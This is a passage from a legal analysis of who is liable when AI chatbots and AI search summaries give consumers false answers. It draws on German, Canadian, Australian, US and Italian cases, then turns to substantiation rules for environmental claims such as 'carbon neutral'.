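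The tribunal found for Moffatt on the basis of negligent misrepresentation, not strict liability. He had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. DLA Piper suggests that *Moffatt* and the Hamm judgment may be signs of a trend towards effectively strict liability for what chatbots tell customers on a company's own website. That describes the main reasoning in Hamm well. In *Moffatt*, however, the tribunal found a lack of care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could accept that the answer was its own and still contest negligence.

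*Moffatt* also carries less legal weight than its fame suggests, because a small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may well not have run on a language model, since Moffatt used it in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT was released. The tribunal's reasoning would have been much the same either way, because it depended on the website being Air Canada's.

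### When the software summarizes other people's pages

Aesthetify and Air Canada were answering questions about themselves, whereas Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its search engine generates and places above the usual links, draw on pages that Google did not write. In January 2026, a search for the Munich publisher Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that opened with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It then listed typical tricks, such as luring customers into paid subscriptions, and recommended what readers should do. The software had confused the publisher and a related company with other firms. None of the linked pages connected the two companies with those firms, and the first source listed did not mention the two companies.

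On 28 May 2026 a regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) in Munich granted the two publishers an interim injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026). The publishers were the subject of the false statements rather than customers who might believe them, so they relied on personality rights and not on consumer law. In Germany these rights protect a company's reputation as well as a person's. The court therefore did not directly address when a statement misleads a consumer. The case is relevant here because of how the judges decided that the overviews were Google's own statements.

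German law distinguishes between someone who causes this kind of harm directly and someone who only contributes to it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice treated search engines as contributors, which have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. It reasoned that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a search engine cannot easily investigate the pages it finds because it has no relationship with the people who wrote them.

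LG München I held that Google had caused the harm directly. A list of links shows users where other people have written something, while the overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings. The judges considered it most important that the overview also contained claims found in none of the sources. They held that the reasons for sparing search engines did not apply, because Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting the people who wrote them, and people can still use the internet through links without overviews. The judges also rejected the argument that users know they should check.

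They also pointed to a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites over the invented claims, because those owners had never made them. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, nobody would be accountable for a false claim that takes some investigation to disprove. The heater case would have the same gap, because no supplier or employee ever promised 60 days.

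The gap is a good reason to hold Google responsible for more than obvious violations. It is a weaker reason to make Google liable as soon as a false overview appears, since a duty to investigate every complaint, whether or not the violation is obvious, would also close most of the gap. The judges thought it conceivable to limit liability in this way but did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained to Google by email and through its online form, and a similar overview still appeared afterwards.

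The injunction forbids Google to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for violations, and Google must pay 80% of the court costs. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, one of the publishers' failed requests concerned an accusation that appeared in neither overview. Readers might have inferred it, but the court would not issue a ban over a conclusion they had to draw for themselves.

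Google at first said it was reviewing the decision. By 13 June it had announced that it disagreed and planned to appeal, as The Star's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports. Under German procedure, interim injunction cases cannot go to the Federal Court of Justice, so the appeal would end at Munich's higher regional court. The Hamm case is not an interim one, so it is more likely to lead to a ruling from the Federal Court.

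A Hamburg court had already applied personality rights law to an AI assistant's statement in September 2025, in case 324 O 461/25. xAI's chatbot Grok had falsely stated on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received public money. The court issued an interim order against xAI, reasoning that the company had made the statement its own by publishing it on Grok's account. The case was easier than Munich's in one respect, because the post appeared under the chatbot's own name and not above other people's search results.

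Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the Munich, Hamburg and Hamm rulings as converging, and concludes that a firm is now responsible for all of its generative AI's output to the public. That conclusion is too broad, because four days after the Munich decision, LG Berlin II (2026) refused to treat Google's AI texts as Google's own content.

The Berlin claimant sold branded perfumes, and Google's AI features answered users' questions by naming cheaper imitations and linking to their sellers. The claimant sued mainly for trade mark infringement, which required it to show that Google was using the marks in its own commercial communication and could direct their use. The judges rejected both points. In their view, a reasonably attentive user recognizes an AI overview as a new format for search results. Google had no decisive influence on the content, which depended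 on what other people had published. A separate claim under the Unfair Competition Act failed because a search engine and a perfume seller do not compete.

SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the Munich and Berlin decisions are not necessarily contradictory. The perfume texts stayed close to their sources, while the overview about the publishers added accusations that no source contained. This explains the different results, but the courts still disagree about Google's control. The Munich judges held that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, while the Berlin judges held that Google did not steer what the texts contained. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because Google designs how its software selects and summarizes pages that other people write.

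The retailer would gain little from the Berlin decision. Its assistant answers questions about its own goods and terms on its own website to sell heaters, so the answers are part of its commercial communication on any reading.

### An advertiser's words

Australia's High Court made a similar distinction long before AI Overviews, in *Google Inc v ACCC* (2013). The case concerned sponsored links, the paid advertisements that Google displayed with its search results. Someone who searched for Harvey World Travel, a travel agency, could see an advertisement with that name as its headline and a link to STA Travel, a competitor. The advertisement was misleading because it suggested a connection between the two agencies. The regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, argued that Google had itself engaged in misleading conduct by displaying it. An appeal court agreed, reasoning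 that the display was Google's response to the user's search.

The High Court unanimously reversed that decision. The advertiser had chosen the headline, the text, the web address and the keywords that triggered the advertisement, and Google's software had only displayed them. Ordinary users would have understood that the message came from the advertiser, and would not have thought Google was adopting or endorsing it. Google was much like a newspaper printing an advertisement.

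This decision concerned the predecessor of section 18, so it shows that even when a law does not require intent, a court must still identify who made the statement. It also shows that controlling the software is not enough to make a statement one's own. Google had written the program, earned money from each click and could have removed the advertisement, but it was not Google's statement because somebody else had made it. In *Trivago*, by contrast, the misleading suggestion that the green offer was the cheapest came from Trivago's own website design, not from any of the booking sites.

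An assistant could sometimes benefit from the 2013 ruling. Suppose the heater's manufacturer had described it as carbon neutral, and the assistant had replied, "The manufacturer describes this heater as carbon neutral." The retailer would then be passing on another firm's claim and saying so, although a court might still find that a shop endorses what it tells customers about its own stock. If the assistant had instead replied, "Yes, it's carbon neutral", the retailer would appear to vouch for the claim. In the heater example, the manufacturer had made no such claim, so the retailer could not have been passing one on.

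### Statutes against blaming the AI

Two American states have dealt with the autonomy argument by statute. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, applies to civil cases in which the plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so the law covers both developers and deployers. DLA Piper notes that defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, meaning the share of blame that belongs to others.

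Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 has a narrower scope but addresses statements more directly. Under the Act, a business that breaks a law enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement or carried out the unlawful act. The legislature amended the Act in 2025, mainly to narrow its separate rules on when a business must disclose that a customer is dealing with AI, but kept the ban on this defence.

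Neither statute creates a new kind of liability. A Californian customer suing for fraud still has to prove what somebody at the company knew, and one suing for negligence still has to prove carelessness. The statutes remove Aesthetify's argument that an autonomous system's output is nobody's act. Their effect is hard to judge because American courts had shown no sign of accepting that argument. In June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American decision on a case like Aesthetify's.

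### The argument for attribution

Put together, the judgments support an argument with four premises:

1. A company can make a statement through a machine even if no person chose the particular words.
2. The company decided to use this assistant to communicate with the public.
3. The company has enough influence over what the assistant tells people.
4. The answer is not another person's statement that the company is merely passing on.

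If all four are true, the answer is the company's own statement.

The autonomy argument is an objection to the first premise. The problem with accepting it is that this would reward automation, because a shop could avoid liability for what its customers are told by replacing its clerks with software. The argument is stronger where liability depends on knowledge or blame, since nobody knew of the particular answer. But a statement can be attributed to a company without blaming the company for it, as with a shop's misprints.

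The second premise is rarely disputed, though it could be. If a fraudster builds a fake assistant with the retailer's logo, the retailer did not decide to use it. The case is harder if an intruder rewrites the real assistant's instructions, because the retailer did deploy that assistant, but someone outside the company wrote the false statement.

It is unclear how much influence the third premise requires. The Hamm judges inferred influence from a successful repair, but almost any deployer can add a filter or switch its assistant off. If that is enough, nearly every deployer satisfies the premise. If more is required, a small shop that rents a finished assistant and can change only the greeting might escape responsibility, and it would be odd to favor the shop for choosing a product it could not supervise. Courts will probably accept a low threshold when the assistant speaks for the shop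 on the shop's own website.

Most of the difficult cases therefore depend on the fourth premise. It distinguishes the advertisement in *Google Inc v ACCC* from the invented accusations in Munich, although Google controlled the software in both cases. It also explains why users' impressions mattered to the courts in Munich, Berlin and Australia, since a company can adopt someone else's words by appearing to vouch for them. The Hamm judges did not need to consider where users thought the answers came from, because there was no outside author whose words Aesthetify could have been passing on.

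All four premises hold for the retailer. It chose to put the assistant on its website, connected it to its own policies, and could have tested or restricted answers about returns. Nobody outside the company had promised 60 days.

### Leading questions

The Hamm judges did not decide whether a company is also liable for false statements that a user provokes with a slanted question, because they considered the questions to Aesthetify's chatbot neither slanted nor suggestive. That was rather generous, since one question asked which specialist title the two doctors held. It assumed that they held one, and language models tend to accept such assumptions. If that question was not suggestive, any exception for slanted questions will be narrow.

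In the Munich case, Google could hardly have blamed users for provoking the result by including the word "scam" in their searches, because its own autocomplete function suggested the word to anyone who typed in the publisher's name. This matters to deployers because many chat windows offer ready-made questions, and a retailer whose window suggests "Is this heater carbon neutral?" has itself written the leading question.

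Suppose the customer with the heater had typed, "I have 60 days to return this, don't I?", and the assistant had answered "Yes". The first three premises are still true. So is the fourth, because she supplied the figure but not the confirmation she wanted from the shop. A clerk who agreed with her would have misinformed her in the same way. Customers often phrase questions like this when they half remember something, so it is foreseeable that an assistant that tends to agree will mislead some of them, and they are hardly tricking it by asking.

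The answer is different if a user instructs the assistant to reply to everything with "You have 60 days" and posts a screenshot of the result. The user wrote the statement and used the assistant to display it, so the fourth premise fails. The user was not misled, and if other people believe the screenshot, the user has misled them.

A customer who keeps arguing falls between these cases. The assistant first tells her 14 days, she insists on 60, and after the fourth message it agrees. The final answer still seems to be the retailer's, since she asked the shop to confirm its policy and it did. She would have difficulty meeting the test for misleading statements, because a reasonable person given two different figures by the same source would be less likely to trust the one she had to argue for. Attribution would be a poor way to account for her persistence, because a court that held that her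 pressure made the statement hers would also have to decide how much insistence makes a customer the author of a shop's answer.

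## Do warnings and source links stop an answer from misleading?

Many assistants have a permanent notice under the chat window, such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." Suppose the retailer's assistant showed such a notice and linked to the real returns page when it answered "60 days". The retailer could accept that the answer was its own and still deny that it misled anyone. It would argue that everyone knows assistants make mistakes, so a reasonable customer will check an answer before acting on it, and the answer therefore cannot mislead her.

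General distrust of AI evidently does not make people check its output. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, fewer than half were willing to trust AI systems, but about two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

It isn't clearly unreasonable for customers to leave answers unchecked. If an assistant is right 99 times in 100, a customer who knows this should still be about 99% sure of a typical answer, and few people spend five minutes checking something that is almost certainly true. The notice doesn't help her much, because it appears under correct answers too. If the assistant were often wrong, the notice would give her a strong reason to check, but the retailer would then have to justify using the assistant to answer customers.

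### Small print

Australia's High Court rejected a similar argument about what consumers know in *ACCC v TPG* (2013). TPG, an internet provider, advertised unlimited broadband for A$29.99 a month in large type. Much smaller text disclosed that customers also had to rent a telephone line from TPG for another A$30 a month. An appeal court had excused most of the advertisements, partly because consumers knew that companies often sold broadband and telephone lines together. The High Court held that this knowledge did not cancel the dominant message of a low price, and it restored a penalty of A$2 million. A consumer can know that bundles exist without knowing that this offer is one, just as a customer can know that assistants make mistakes without knowing that the answer "60 days" is wrong.

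The comparison is imperfect, because people glance at advertisements but usually read the answer to a question they have asked. They are therefore more likely to notice a warning next to the answer, and also more likely to remember the answer.

In the United States, the FTC expects disclosures to be "clear and conspicuous". It looks at how close they are to the claim, how prominent they are, whether ordinary people can understand them and whether anything else on the page distracts from them. Under its 2013 guidance on online advertising, a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot cure a false one, so a business whose disclosure contradicts an important claim has to change the claim. "60 days" is false, so under this guidance even a large, clear note giving the correct period would not be enough if the assistant's answer stayed the same.

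### The sceptical user in court

Aesthetify, the beauty company in the Hamm case, argued that its chatbot's false answers could not affect anyone's decision. It claimed that users knew chatbots made mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles on its website, which were correct. The judges found no basis in established experience for assuming that consumers think this way. In their view, many people especially trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. They added that if customers distrusted chatbots, Aesthetify would surely not have chosen one to communicate with them.

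The judges cited no evidence for their claim about trust in machines, and it may become less accurate as people get used to AI errors. Their point about Aesthetify's own choice is stronger. A company might install a chatbot to save on staff even if customers only half believe it, but it would save little if they all phoned to confirm its answers.

Google made a similar argument in Munich about the overview that wrongly linked a publisher to scams. It pointed to the source links, and its lawyers said users know not to trust AI blindly. The court, LG München I, compared the overview to the front page of a newspaper. Under German law, a publisher can be liable for a false headline that can be understood on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The overview could also be understood on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable,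 so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the overview would be much less useful if people had to open every link to verify it.

A prominent warning inside the overview might address the first of these reasons by giving users a reason to check. It would not address the second, because a summary loses most of its benefit if users have to go to every source.

Google's links helped it more in Berlin. It argued there that they showed users where the information came from, and LG Berlin II did not treat the AI texts as Google's own content. A link can therefore support a company's argument that it is passing on someone else's claim. The link helps little when the linked page doesn't contain the claim, as in Munich, or contradicts it, as the retailer's returns page would.

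A correction within the answer is more effective, as a case the Frankfurt Regional Court decided on 10 September 2025 (2-06 O 271/25) shows. Google's overview on penis enlargement described surgeons severing the part of the penis hidden inside the body and moving it outside, when in fact they cut the ligaments that hold it in place. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that a group of doctors sought an urgent order against Google under competition law and the EU's Digital Markets Act, fearing that the description would frighten patients away.

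The judges refused the order because the overview, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false". According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*, the bullet points that followed explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments, and the judges thought readers would understand the operation from the full text. They thought an objectively false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business and favoured strict standards of accuracy for health information. They did not rule on whether the label "Overview with AI" was a sufficient warning.

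The Frankfurt court's patient reader and the Munich court's front-page reader seem to be different people, but the texts were different too. In the Frankfurt case, the answer clarified its misleading sentence a few lines later, while nothing in the Munich overview corrected the accusation. Even so, the Frankfurt court was generous to Google, since a nervous patient might well stop reading at "severed".

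The best-known American decision gives warnings more weight. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the position of the journalist who received the answer would not have taken it as fact. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and ChatGPT had also indicated in earlier replies that it could not open the document the journalist was asking about. He also had other information, which he soon used to establish that the accusation was false. The judge ruled against Walters on other grounds too, including fault. The decision therefore gives only weak support to a shop that shows a standard one-sentence warning to customers who know only what the assistant tells them about its returns policy.

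### Italy's negotiated warnings

While German judges gave little weight to users' supposed scepticism, Italy's competition authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, demanded better warnings. In April 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek for telling users too little about hallucinations. DeepSeek already displayed the notice "Generated by AI, for reference only" under its chat box and a similar line inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and it considered users sufficiently informed. In its decision, the authority criticized the notice as generic and noted that it was in English even for people in Italy writing in Italian (AGCM, 2025).

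DeepSeek settled the case by offering commitments. It promised a permanent notice in Italian under the chat box, telling users that the content was AI-generated, might contain inaccuracies and should always be checked. A similar notice would appear above the button on the registration page, and a shorter one inside answers on sensitive subjects. DeepSeek also agreed to translate its terms of use and to work on reducing hallucinations through better training data, further post-training and access to authoritative sources.

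The authority expected the new notice to be effective because of its wording, language, visual prominence and link to the terms. It singled out the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies. It considered the improved information sufficient to resolve the case and the technical work welcome but not necessary.

In the case described in AGCM (2026), the French developer Mistral argued that AI hallucinations were common knowledge and that it had a help page about them. Mistral still agreed to display a permanent notice that its assistant, Le Chat, can make mistakes and that users should check the answers. Its phone app has less space, so the notice there only warns of possible errors and links to more information.

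A third case concerned Nova AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots through one interface. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) announced that the authority had closed all three cases without finding an infringement. The authority therefore never ruled on Mistral's argument about common knowledge. In November 2026 it opened another investigation, into Use AI, which sells access to several companies' models through a single subscription. The authority's concerns include information about hallucinations and trial offers that turn into paid subscriptions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust*. The investigation is due to end within 270 days.

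These cases concerned what companies tell users about their assistants. The authority wanted consumers to be able to decide whether, when and how to use the services, and a general warning may be enough for that. It did not decide that a warning rules out a complaint about a particular false answer. A retailer that copied DeepSeek's notice might avoid being accused of hiding the risk of errors, but it would still have told a customer "60 days".

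### What people do with links and warnings

The Italian authority assessed the notices by their design and cited no test of whether people act on them. The available research suggests that few people follow source links in everyday use. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of the visits where one appeared. Clicks are an imperfect measure of belief, since many searches are too trivial to check and some people may have ignored the summary as well as its links. Still, the front-page reader the Munich judges described appears to be very common.

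Source links can help people who have a reason to be careful. In a 2025 experiment, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Participants relied less on the model's wrong answers when it provided sources. Explanations without sources made them rely more on right and wrong answers alike. But these participants were trying to answer correctly, and most shoppers put less effort into understanding a returns policy.

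General warnings, by contrast, can make people more suspicious of every answer, so that they reject some good ones too. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people a model's advice on logic questions and on estimating quantities in pictures, and tested a disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging blind reliance on that advice. The measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but they generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model.

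Doubt expressed in the answer itself looks more promising. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the engine less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People still accepted some wrong answers even with the first-person wording. None of these experiments tested a shop's AI assistant, which customers may trust more because they expect a shop to know its own rules.

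### A better warning for the heater

The retailer's permanent notice would probably fail under all four consumer law tests. It doesn't mention returns, and the customer would have seen the same sentence if the assistant had correctly answered "14 days". She would be more likely to read a larger notice, or one closer to the answer, but she would still learn nothing from it about this answer.

The link to the returns page is not much better, since Air Canada lost despite linking to the correct policy. A link may even make the false answer more convincing, because a customer who sees "60 days" above it will assume the figure comes from the returns page.

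A useful warning has to be specific to the answer and give the customer something practical to do. For example, the assistant could reply, "I'm not sure about the return period for heaters. Please check the returns page before you buy." This reply gives no figure, so it can't mislead the customer about the period. Adding "but I think it's 60 days" is riskier, because many people will remember the number and forget the doubt. The assistant also has to warn selectively, because customers will learn to skip a warning that appears in every answer, as they do a permanent notice. The software therefore needs some way to recognize doubtful answers, and a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence will not trigger the warning.

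For returns, a simpler option is for the retailer's software to display the relevant paragraph of the policy word for word and stop the model from stating the return period itself. If the software displayed the paragraph below a generated "60 days", the customer would see two different figures. By Frankfurt's reasoning, the answer as a whole might not be misleading, but the FTC's guidance would still require the retailer to correct the first figure.

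A good warning matters more where a customer must prove that she reasonably relied on the answer, as in Pennsylvania or in a negligence claim like Moffatt's. If the assistant clearly told her to confirm the return period and she did not, she could lose, even if a regulator could still act against the retailer.

A warning to "check this information" helps less with the carbon-neutral answer. A customer can check a return period against the returns page in a minute, but she can't check the heater's emissions, because the retailer has no records of them and she can't measure them herself.

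## Environmental claims and the duty to hold proof before speaking

The retailer's assistant has called the heater carbon neutral, although neither the retailer nor the customer has measured its emissions. Rules on environmental marketing make the seller responsible for this missing information by requiring substantiation, which is evidence a business must hold before it makes a claim. A regulator can therefore ask what evidence the retailer had when the assistant answered, without having to work out the heater's carbon footprint. If the retailer had none, that may be enough to make the answer unlawful.

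The American version of this duty began with a 1972 FTC case over Pfizer's advertisements claiming that Un-Burn relieved sunburn pain. The agency dismissed the complaint but announced that a company acts unfairly if it makes a factual claim about a product without a reasonable basis. In a 1984 policy statement, it added a reason that fits deception law better. People who read a factual claim assume that the seller has grounds for it, so a seller without grounds misleads them on that point even if the product works.

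A seller can therefore break the law by making a true claim without already having evidence for it. A study commissioned after a complaint does not meet this requirement, although the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case. How much evidence the seller needs depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

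### The Green Guides

The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), usually known as the Green Guides, explain how this duty applies to environmental claims. They are guidance and bind neither the agency nor the public, so in court the FTC must still prove that a claim was deceptive under section 5. The agency began reviewing the guides in 2022, but the 2012 text was still in place in July 2026.

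Under the guides, a business must first identify every claim that an advertisement reasonably conveys, including implied ones, and then have a reasonable basis for each. For environmental claims, this often means tests or studies that qualified people have conducted objectively using methods accepted in their profession. A literally true statement can fail this standard. If a manufacturer raises the recycled content of a rug from 2% to 3%, it can truthfully advertise "50% more recycled content", but the FTC expects shoppers to think the increase is significant.

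The guides advise against unqualified general claims such as "eco-friendly". Shoppers may take the phrase to mean that a product does no environmental harm, which hardly any seller could prove. Pictures can convey the same message, as in the FTC's example of an advertisement showing a laser printer in a bird's nest in a forest. A seller can usually solve the problem by narrowing the claim. For example, "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" is acceptable if the second half is prominent, nearly all of the product is recycled material, and using that material makes the product better for the environment overall.

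The buyer of a carbon offset pays for emissions to be reduced somewhere else, then subtracts that reduction from its own emissions. The guides permit claims about offsets under certain conditions. Sellers must count reductions by reliable methods and not sell the same one twice. They must disclose if a reduction is two or more years away, and may not sell a reduction that the law already required. If state law requires a landfill to capture its methane, for example, the capture would have happened without the customer's money. The guides do not define "carbon neutral", so an American seller with sound offsets can probably use the phrase if it explains what the phrase means.

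Certificates don't replace evidence either. In one example in the guides, an independent body awards a seal called "EarthSmart" for low chemical emissions during use. Without an explanation, the seal suggests that the product is good for the environment in general and that the certifier checked all the benefits this implies, so the seller has to state what the certificate covers. An assistant that answers "Yes, it's certified" could mislead a customer in the same way, even if the certificate exists.

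### Claims the EU has banned outright

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) amends the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and member states had to apply it from 27 September 2026. It adds several green claims to the older directive's blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority that proves that a trader used a blacklisted practice need not also show that the practice was likely to change anyone's decision.

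One new entry covers generic environmental claims. A claim is generic if it is written or spoken, is not part of a sustainability label, and comes without a clear and prominent specification "on the same medium". The directive's examples include "green", "climate friendly" and "energy efficient". A business may use such words only if it can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance" relevant to the whole claim. It can do this by complying with the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised national ecolabel, or by holding a top rating under other EU law, such as energy class A. An energy rating can support "energy efficient" but not "sustainable", which also concerns matters like working conditions. The ban does not cover specific claims, such as a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources, but these must still be accurate.

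Another entry bans claims about a whole product or business that are true of only part of it. "Made with recycled material" is unlawful if only the box is recycled.

The entry on offsets is stricter and goes beyond a duty to hold proof. A business may not claim, on the basis of offsetting, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive greenhouse gas impact, even if it has excellent evidence about the offsets. The directive's examples include "climate neutral" and "CO2 neutral certified". Lawmakers did not consider a reduction elsewhere equivalent to a product's own impact over its life. A company can still advertise that it pays for climate projects, provided it does so without misleading anyone.

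The EU rules are less explicit than the American ones about when a business must have its evidence. The ban on generic claims applies to a trader that "is not able to demonstrate" the required performance, and Article 12 of the older directive lets courts demand evidence for factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader produces none. A business can lose under either rule because it has no evidence, but neither expressly requires it to have had the evidence when it made the claim. A retailer that called a heater "energy efficient" without checking, and later found that the heater had held the top rating all along, would have a better argument in the EU than before the FTC.

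A directive generally binds companies only through national law, and on 28 September 2026 the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, complained in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* that too many member states were late. The meaning of "generic" is also unsettled. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) gives only its staff's preliminary views, and the law firm Bird & Bird, in *EU Commission publishes FAQ on the Empowering Consumers Directive*, found that the Commission's answers add little to the definition. Another law firm, Linklaters (2026), notes that the new rules also cover products already on the market. An assistant can therefore break these rules by retrieving a product description written in 2023, before they existed.

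### Stricter rules that governments reconsidered

The EU planned a second law, the Green Claims Directive, under which an accredited independent body would check claims before businesses made them. The European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims* traces the proposal's history. The Commission proposed the directive in March 2023, and a year later Parliament adopted its position by 467 votes to 65. Member states' governments wanted a simpler procedure for less complex claims. On 20 June 2025, after negotiators had met twice, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. The third meeting, due three days later, did not take place.

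Sources disagree on whether the proposed Green Claims Directive has been withdrawn. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Withdrawal of the Green Claims Directive* treats the withdrawal as complete and attributes it to the burden on companies and disputes over how to calculate environmental footprints, but the Commission's programme for 2026 listed the proposal as pending. Under a 2015 Court of Justice ruling, the Commission may withdraw a proposal only when it has good reason, such as deadlock (Euronews, 2025). *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force* (Segal, 2026) reported that the proposal was still paused at the end of September 2026. The *Commission work programme 2027* (European Commission, 2026) then proposed dropping initiatives that lacked support, and *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (Bonini, 2026) counted 18 withdrawals. The directive looks unlikely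 to be revived, whatever its formal status.

Since June 2024, Canada's Competition Act has required a business that advertises a product's environmental benefits to base the claim on an "adequate and proper test". A business that advertises its own environmental benefits must adequately substantiate the claim under an "internationally recognized methodology". In both cases, the business has to prove that it met the standard. Companies complained that nobody knew which methodologies qualified, and in its November 2025 budget the government accepted that parts of the law were creating uncertainty for investors. Its budget bill proposed deleting the reference to international methodologies and limiting private parties' ability to bring greenwashing cases. The bill kept the testing rule for products, which covers claims about a heater.

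### Companies that had evidence for something else

Courts have penalized or stopped environmental claims without finding that anyone intended to deceive. In three well-known cases, the company had some evidence, but that evidence did not support what the audience took the claim to mean.

Clorox's Australian subsidiary sold Glad rubbish bags labelled "50% Ocean Plastic Recycled". Collectors had gathered the recycled plastic on land, in Indonesian communities up to 50 kilometres from the shore, where it might otherwise have ended up in the sea. Clorox admitted that the packaging was misleading, and in April 2025 the Federal Court of Australia ordered it to pay A$8.25 million. The court made no finding that Clorox had meant to deceive anyone. The packaging left out the word "bound" from the trade term "ocean-bound plastic", and a language model shortening a supplier's description could easily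 do the same.

Vanguard's Australian business offered an "ethically conscious" bond fund and told investors it screened out companies in industries such as fossil fuels. The fund followed an index compiled by other firms, whose screening did not cover a large share of the bond issuers. Vanguard discovered the problem and reported it to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission. In September 2024 Justice O'Bryan ordered Vanguard to pay A$12.9 million. The judge did not find that Vanguard had deliberately misled anyone, but the screening was the fund's main selling point, and Vanguard was responsible for knowing what the index covered. A retailer that connects its assistant to a supplier's database takes a similar risk if it doesn't know which products the supplier has assessed.

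The third company, the German sweet manufacturer Katjes, advertised in a food industry newspaper that it had produced all its goods in a "klimaneutral" (climate neutral) way since 2021. Its factories emitted carbon dioxide, and Katjes was paying for climate projects to compensate. The advertisement referred readers to a partner's website for details. Two lower courts accepted the advertisement, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled against it in June 2024. The court reasoned that "climate neutral" can mean either avoiding emissions or paying to offset them, and that the two are not equivalent because avoiding emissions takes priority in protecting the climate. The advertisement itself therefore had to explain which one Katjes meant. The court ordered Katjes to stop but imposed no fine, and the company's intent played no part in the decision. Under the new EU rules, an offset-based claim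 like this about a product would be unlawful even with an explanation.

The outcomes differed because the claimants asked for different things. The Australian regulators wanted penalties, so the judges had to consider how blameworthy the companies were. The German claimant, an association that polices unfair competition, wanted only an order to stop, as CHS did in the Austrian travel agency case.

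### Repeating what the manufacturer said

Retailers seldom test the goods they sell, so most of what they know about a heater's environmental record comes from its manufacturer. Suppose, contrary to the example so far, that the manufacturer's data sheet had described the heater as carbon neutral and the assistant had repeated this as fact. The retailer would then have had a document on file that contained the claim but no evidence for it.

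In 2022 the US FTC brought cases against Kohl's and Walmart for selling rayon textiles as bamboo and promoting them as environmentally friendly, although turning bamboo into rayon involves toxic chemicals. Kohl's agreed to pay US$2.5 million and Walmart US$3 million. The FTC could seek civil penalties because it had warned both retailers about such claims years earlier, and the penalty provision requires actual knowledge that the practice is unlawful. Without the warnings, it could still have sought an order barring them from repeating the claims.

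The EU directive treats sellers differently depending on the subject. On durability, the European Parliament and Council accept in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text, that manufacturers know how long their goods last and that sellers should rely on reliable information from them. The recitals contain no equivalent sentence for generic environmental claims or for offsets. That omission isn't conclusive, but the wording of the ban also suggests that sellers can't simply rely on what manufacturers tell them, because it requires "the trader" making the claim to demonstrate the product's performance. A retailer could probably meet this requirement with the manufacturer's Ecolabel certificate, without doing its own tests, but the manufacturer's assurance that the heater is "green" would not be enough.

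Naming the manufacturer as the source might not help a shop, since the shop can appear to endorse what it passes on about its own stock. The EU definition of an environmental claim also covers messages that only imply an environmental benefit. A shop that answers a customer's question with "The manufacturer describes it as carbon neutral" could easily imply one. Some laws give a defence to a retailer that took reasonable care in relying on its supplier.

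### The "carbon neutral" answer

In the original example, no one had described the heater as carbon neutral before the assistant did. If the answer counts as the retailer's own, as the German and Canadian chatbot decisions suggest, the retailer would first have to establish what it conveys under the Green Guides. The guides apply to marketing in any medium, which plainly includes a reply about a product on a shop's website. A reasonable customer might understand "carbon neutral" to mean that making the heater caused no net emissions, or that using it causes none. The second reading is especially hard to support because an electric heater's emissions depend on how the customer's electricity is generated, which the retailer doesn't know.

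The FTC would then ask what basis the retailer had for each reading of the claim at the time of the answer. The retailer had none, so the claim was deceptive if it mattered to the customer, and her question about the heater suggests that it did. Even if the manufacturer had bought offsets for every heater it made, the retailer would still have made the claim without a basis, although the agency might see little point in suing.

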